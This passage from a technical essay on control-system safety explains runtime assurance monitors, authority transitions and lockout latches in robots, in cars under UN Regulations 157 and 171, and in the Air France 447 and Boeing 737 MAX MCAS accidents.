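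On a short test course, the drone averaged 10 seconds with the advanced controller alone, 14 seconds with SOTER, and 24 seconds with the safe controller alone. It sometimes collided with obstacles when using only the advanced controller. In a longer simulation, it flew about 1,500 kilometres in 104 hours. The advanced controllers were in control more than 96 percent of the time, and the safe controllers took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times.

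The drone also crashed 34 times, despite the proof. In every case the monitor had switched correctly, but the operating system hadn't run the safe controller in time. The proof depends on that controller always running within Δ, and Desai and colleagues believe that an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent these crashes. The proof also depends on accurate position estimates, which the inspection robot would lack in the steam. A designer could widen every margin by the largest expected position error, but would first have to know how large that error can get.

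### Recent versions

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a dwell time to prevent a mobile robot from chattering between controllers. The safe controller takes over when the robot is about to leave the region where that controller can stabilise it, and keeps control long enough to do so.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) give a robot several safe controllers and compute the safe region for its current context while it drives. A region that fits the context lets the advanced controller stay in control more often than a region designed for the worst case. The decision takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

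Avoiding a collision can also leave a vehicle unable to finish its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore checks whether a high-level command would still let the vehicle pass its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A monitor on the inspection robot could use a similar check to reject a detour that would leave too little battery for the return trip.

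### When the fallback is a person

The inspection robot's transition rules lower its authority by giving more control to the operator. But Simplex requires a fallback that has been proven safe, and nobody can prove how an operator will behave. The safe controller should therefore be a program that stops the robot. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller doesn't have to do everything the advanced one does.

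A machine that can't stop needs a safe region large enough to cover the takeover. *Multi-Agent Transportation of Free-Flyers in Microgravity Via Pushing Interaction Under Human-in-the-Loop Control* (2026) solves a similar problem for free-flying robots that push an object under an operator's commands. The object is uncontrolled for a fixed time while the robots move to new positions around it. They start moving only when the object is in a smaller region, from which it is certain to stay inside the larger safe region until they finish.

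The same calculation could apply to a human takeover. A vehicle that drifts at half a metre a second for ten seconds needs five metres of clear space. With the takeover times assumed earlier, 0.8 percent of operators would still be too late. The physical part of the guarantee is certain if the drift speed is right, but the human part is only a probability. Neogi and colleagues similarly argue that aircraft safety assessments shouldn't count on a pilot to correct a fault if the pilot lacks the time, awareness or practised skill to do it.

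Runtime assurance can also treat the human as the unverified controller. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes a monitor for spacecraft that works the same way whether the commands come from an AI system or a human operator. It passes on commands that keep the spacecraft safe and changes those that don't.

On the inspection robot, such a monitor would limit the operator's override, which has so far been unconditional. The operator could still switch to manual at any moment, but the monitor would block a joystick command that would take the robot over the ledge. This is sensible when the distance reading is correct. If steam causes a false ledge reading on a clear floor, however, the monitor could trap the robot even though the operator can see a safe way out. The designer would have to decide whether the operator may switch the monitor off, based on whether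 the operator or the sensor is more likely to be wrong in the steam.

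## Authority transitions in cars and aircraft

Cars and airliners already use transition rules like the inspection robot's. The rules differ most in what happens after the machine loses authority. Some restore it automatically, some restore it only when the human re-engages the system, and some lock the machine out until the driver restarts the engine.

### A car that asks its driver to take over

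The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate without further driver input. They work only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The top speed is 130 km/h, or 60 km/h for a car that can't change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation.

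This is traded control, and the rules form a small state machine. During a transition demand, the system keeps driving while it prompts the driver to take over. In a minimum risk manoeuvre, the system slows the car to a stop with the hazard lights on.

| From | To | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Active | A deliberate action by the driver, with every activation condition met |
| Active | Transition demand | A failure, a condition that no longer holds, or an event that the system can't handle |
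| Transition demand | Off | The driver takes over |
| Transition demand | Minimum risk manoeuvre | No takeover, 10 seconds after the demand began at the earliest |
| Active or transition demand | Minimum risk manoeuvre | A severe failure, with no wait required |
| Minimum risk manoeuvre | Off | The driver takes over or the car stops |

The activation conditions include a belted and available driver, suitable road and weather, a successful self-check and a working data recorder. Even when all of them are met, a human must activate the system. Requiring a human for every increase in the system's authority prevents chattering, or rapid switching between authority levels, without a hysteresis band.

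The transition demand is also a latch. Once it starts, it ends only when the driver takes over or the minimum risk manoeuvre begins. If a burst of rain triggers a demand and clears three seconds later, the demand must continue. The driver may have to take over unnecessarily, but the demand never stops while they are reaching for the wheel. The activation rules impose no waiting period after an ordinary takeover, so the driver can switch the system straight back on.

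### Ten seconds, then a stop

A transition demand starts with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. It must escalate within four seconds, and a moving car must then add a vibration or another warning that the driver can feel. Ten seconds after the demand begins, the car may begin to stop, normally aiming to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres in those ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at that rate. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must be able to stop before reaching it, so at 130 km/h the demand has to start at least 524 metres ahead. For an unexpected event, the system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem, which may be less than 524 metres away.

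Most takeovers in simulators take less than ten seconds, but drivers in Merat and colleagues' study needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. The ten-second timer therefore allows time for the driver's first response but not for full recovery. If the driver doesn't respond in time, the car comes to a stop rather than continuing uncontrolled.

After a minimum risk manoeuvre ends, for any reason, a stricter latch keeps the system unavailable until the next engine start. A driver who takes over nine seconds after the demand can reactivate the system at once, but if the manoeuvre begins at ten seconds and the driver takes over at eleven, they lose the system for the rest of the journey unless they stop and restart the engine. The penalty is easy to check and gives drivers a reason to respond promptly, but it treats a driver who responds slowly once the same as one who has been asleep for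 a long time.

The 2023 text doesn't make clear whether an automatic engine restart after an emergency stop releases the latch. The rule that the system must be off after each engine start exempts automatic restarts, such as those of a stop/start system. The text doesn't repeat this exemption for the latch, so an automatic restart might count as a new engine start and release it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, a later supplement changes the terms for the system's status after an engine start.

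### An inattentive driver doesn't get control

The system also keeps an operator score. It may treat the driver as available only if it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it issues a transition demand. Leaving the seat for more than a second or unbuckling the belt triggers a demand directly.

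If a driver falls asleep just after the last confirmed sign and the manufacturer uses all the time allowed, the car warns at 30 seconds, issues the demand at 45 and can begin to stop at 55. At 130 km/h, it has travelled two kilometres by then. The clause requires at least ten seconds between the demand and the manoeuvre but sets no upper limit. The long wait is tolerable only because the system can still drive competently in the meantime.

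When the score falls, the car prompts the driver to take over but does not immediately give up control. If the driver takes hold of the wheel, the system may switch off only after it confirms that they are attentive, for example because they are looking at the road. If the driver does not respond, the car comes to a stop.

### Overrides with conditions

The inspection robot's operator can take manual control unconditionally. Regulation 157 puts conditions on the driver's override, although its introduction promises that the driver can override the system at any time:

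- Steering overrides the system only above a threshold of force and duration, which has to vary with how attentive the driver is.
- Braking harder than the system overrides its speed control and starts a transition demand, but switches the system off only if the driver is holding the wheel.
- The off switch needs protection against accidental use, such as a double press, and the system must make sure that the driver has control of the steering.
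- The system may weaken or suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision, and may delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre.

These conditions prevent a sleeping driver from taking control of the car with an accidental knee movement. They also make the driver's authority depend on the sensors. If the system wrongly detects a collision risk, it can resist the input that would correct the mistake, much as a false ledge reading could trap the robot.

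After the automated driving system switches off, the car can't automatically drop into a lesser mode that continuously steers or controls speed. It may only fade out its steering support to help the driver adjust. The robot, by contrast, passes through shared control as its authority decreases. Shared control would give the driver more help, but a driver who had just taken over might wrongly believe that the car was still steering for them. The regulation avoids this mode error but makes the handover more abrupt.

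### Assistance that monitors the driver

Most cars with automated steering have a less capable system that the driver must supervise throughout. *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) sets the rules for these driver control assistance systems. This is shared control because the driver remains responsible and the system must never prevent them from intervening.

The main risk is overreliance. The introduction to the regulation notes that a better system makes drivers more likely to trust it and supervise it less, so high human trust is a reason for closer monitoring here. The car has to check for hands on the wheel and eyes on the road. Adding up the time limits in the original version, which apply above 10 km/h, gives these latest times:

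| Response by the car | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 15 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Alert to take control without assistance | – | 13 seconds |
| Start of the response to an unavailable driver | 25 seconds | 18 seconds |

If the car can confirm the driver is looking at the road, it may delay the first hands-on request by another five seconds, which delays the later steps too. If the driver ignores every request, the car stops. At 100 km/h, it travels 500 metres in the 18 seconds before that response has to begin.

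The reset is the weak point because a driver can count as visually engaged again after looking at the road for as little as 200 milliseconds. Someone who repeatedly looked at a phone for 4.8 seconds and then glanced up for 0.2 would have their eyes off the road 96 percent of the time without reaching the five-second limit. The regulation therefore also requires manufacturers to detect repeated short glances away. It suggests responding with a longer re-engagement time or an immediate request, but lets manufacturers choose the numbers.

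Even perfect eye tracking would miss a driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else. The regulation acknowledges that these monitors can't directly detect such mental distraction.

Whether the system resumes speed control by itself after an override depends on which pedal the driver used. If the driver accelerated harder than the system, it resumes automatically, but if the driver braked harder, it can't resume until the driver takes a separate action. Requiring that action makes sense because braking may mean that the driver has seen a danger the car missed, whereas accelerating often means only that they want to pass someone. The driver must also be able to override the system by steering with no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of five kilograms.

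The driver has to switch the system on, but it can then move between standby and active as road conditions change. The rules on activation and deactivation require no hysteresis band or minimum time in either state. Manufacturers are therefore largely responsible for preventing the system from switching rapidly back and forth where lane markings are patchy.

### Locking out a driver

If a driver's inattention triggers more than one of these final responses, the manufacturer must ensure that the system stays unavailable until the next engine start. This is an operator score in its simplest form, which counts the responses and latches the system off at the second.

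Under the minimum rule, only final responses count toward a lockout. A driver who looks up after 17 seconds every time may never trigger a lockout, and a driver who does trigger one can clear it by restarting the car. Manufacturers may set stricter rules. Tesla's owner's manuals describe strikes that carry over from one drive to the next, and enough strikes suspend the feature for days. In the 2024 manuals, each seven days of use without a new strike removed one old strike.

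A slow reset like this suits habitual inattention better than a momentary lapse. A driver who was distracted last Tuesday may be fully alert today, but repeated inattention is some evidence of how they are likely to use the system. The slow reset also makes the lockout a stronger deterrent.

Any lockout takes assistance away from drivers who have just proved inattentive. A drowsy driver, for example, loses lane keeping when it might be most useful. The best argument for a lockout is that the assistance may have allowed the driver to stop paying attention. Testing this would require data on how people drive after a lockout, including whether they crash.

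### Fewer hands-on requests

Regulators are already relaxing the hands-on check, one of the two checks on the driver. The first series of amendments to Regulation 171 took effect on 26 September 2025, according to the Spanish edition, the United Nations' *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), the amendments let approved systems start manoeuvres themselves and skip hands-on requests. Another GlobalAutoRegs entry describes a proposal to let cars skip these requests on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. Without the hands-on check, the operator score depends mainly on the camera that monitors the driver's eyes.

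GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) includes the minutes of the United Nations working party that prepares these rules. In January 2026 the working party adopted a draft second series of amendments and sent it for a vote in June. The representative of China, which was drafting its own standard, asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions had been safe enough. The head of the drafting group replied that each new series added uses rather than fixing safety defects. The working party's chair said safety data from any delegation would be welcome.

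That exchange suggests the group had little evidence from real driving on whether the timers and lockouts prevent crashes. Norway's representative welcomed better driver monitoring but worried that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres would bring assistance too close to automated driving. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, made a similar objection in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), calling the technology risky. If a car changes lanes by itself while the driver's hands are in their lap, the driver is in practice supervising, so the research on slow takeovers also applies.

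### Air France 447 and a law that stayed lowered

Airbus airliners have authority levels called flight control laws, which define how the computers turn the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In normal law, the computers limit the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing, so that the pilot can't stall the aircraft even by pulling the sidestick fully back. Alternate law removes some of these protections. Direct law, the lowest of the three, passes the pilot's commands to the surfaces with the least processing.

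The protections depend on airspeed, so the computers must assess the reliability of their own airspeed data. The Airbus A330 has three airspeed measurements. If one disagrees with the other two, the computers reject it. If the remaining two then disagree, the computers drop to alternate law. The aircraft also enters alternate law for ten seconds if the speed value in use falls by more than 30 knots in one second. If the speed has returned close enough to its earlier value after those ten seconds, normal law resumes. Otherwise, alternate law stays in force for the rest of the flight.

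The 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the loss of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched from normal to alternate law. The captain's display showed a wrong speed for 29 seconds, longer than the ten-second window, so the latch engaged. All the speeds were valid again after about a minute, but normal law didn't return. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

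The timing doesn't support the conclusion that the latch caused the crash. The continuous stall warning began about 46 seconds after the disconnection, when the last display may not yet have recovered, so an automatic return to normal law could have come too late. It would also have changed how the aircraft responded while the pilot was pulling back on the stick. The BEA's account of the causes includes the pilot's nose-up commands, the crew's failure to apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed or recognise the stall, and weaknesses in training and in the information on the flight deck.

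The latch is justified because three probes that ice up together can give the same wrong speed, so agreement after a fault is weak evidence that the speeds are right. If the computers restored normal law on false data, they might push the nose down against a pilot who was flying correctly. However, the latch can leave the crew without protection for hours after a fault that lasted a minute. Letting the pilots request normal law once the speeds had agreed for several minutes might shorten that period, but it would add a decision to an already demanding situation.

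Another rule on the same aircraft was more directly misleading. The computers treated the angle of attack as invalid whenever measured speed fell below 60 knots, which also silenced the stall warning. Deep in the stall, the warning could therefore stop when the pilot raised the nose and return when he lowered it, the reverse of what he needed. The designers had reason to distrust the sensor at very low speeds, because an airliner isn't normally flying at 60 knots, but the rule also silenced the warning when the aircraft was still stalled.

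### MCAS and authority that kept coming back

On the Boeing 737 MAX, authority returned to the automation too easily. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail when the angle of attack was high. It operated only in manual flight with the flaps up. The original version relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

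A pilot could stop MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. But this override had a cool-down of only five seconds after the pilot released the switches, and MCAS could then activate again if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack. One activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. If each activation moved it the full 2.5 degrees and the pilot trimmed back only 2, the stabiliser would be 2 degrees further nose-down after four rounds, even though the pilot had overridden the system every time.

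On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. According to the 2019 final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea with 189 people on board.

The same aircraft had flown the previous evening with the same fault. That crew used two cut-out switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, and reached their destination. The switches work as a latch because MCAS can't move the stabiliser until someone restores the power. The two flights together are good evidence that a latched override could stop the cycle, but they aren't a controlled test because the earlier crew also had an additional pilot in the cockpit to help.

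The latching cut-out switches prevented further stabiliser movement, but they also took away the quickest way to undo what MCAS had already done. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the crew used the switches after MCAS had moved the stabiliser. The aircraft was flying very fast, and they couldn't correct the trim with the manual wheel. The flight data show electric trim working again near the end, followed by another MCAS activation. All 157 people on board died.

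Reactivation alone doesn't explain either accident. The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including dependence on one sensor, a repair that left that sensor miscalibrated, missing information in the pilots' manuals, and Boeing's assumptions about how quickly crews would respond. If the sensor had read correctly, the five-second cool-down would probably have done no harm.

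The revised MCAS, which the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in 2020, compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once for each high-angle event, and the pilot can always counter it by pulling on the control column. The sensor comparison is a guard, and the limit of one activation replaces the five-second cool-down with a latch. The drawbacks are that one failed sensor now disables MCAS and that a pilot who has overridden it during a real high-angle event has to finish the recovery without it.
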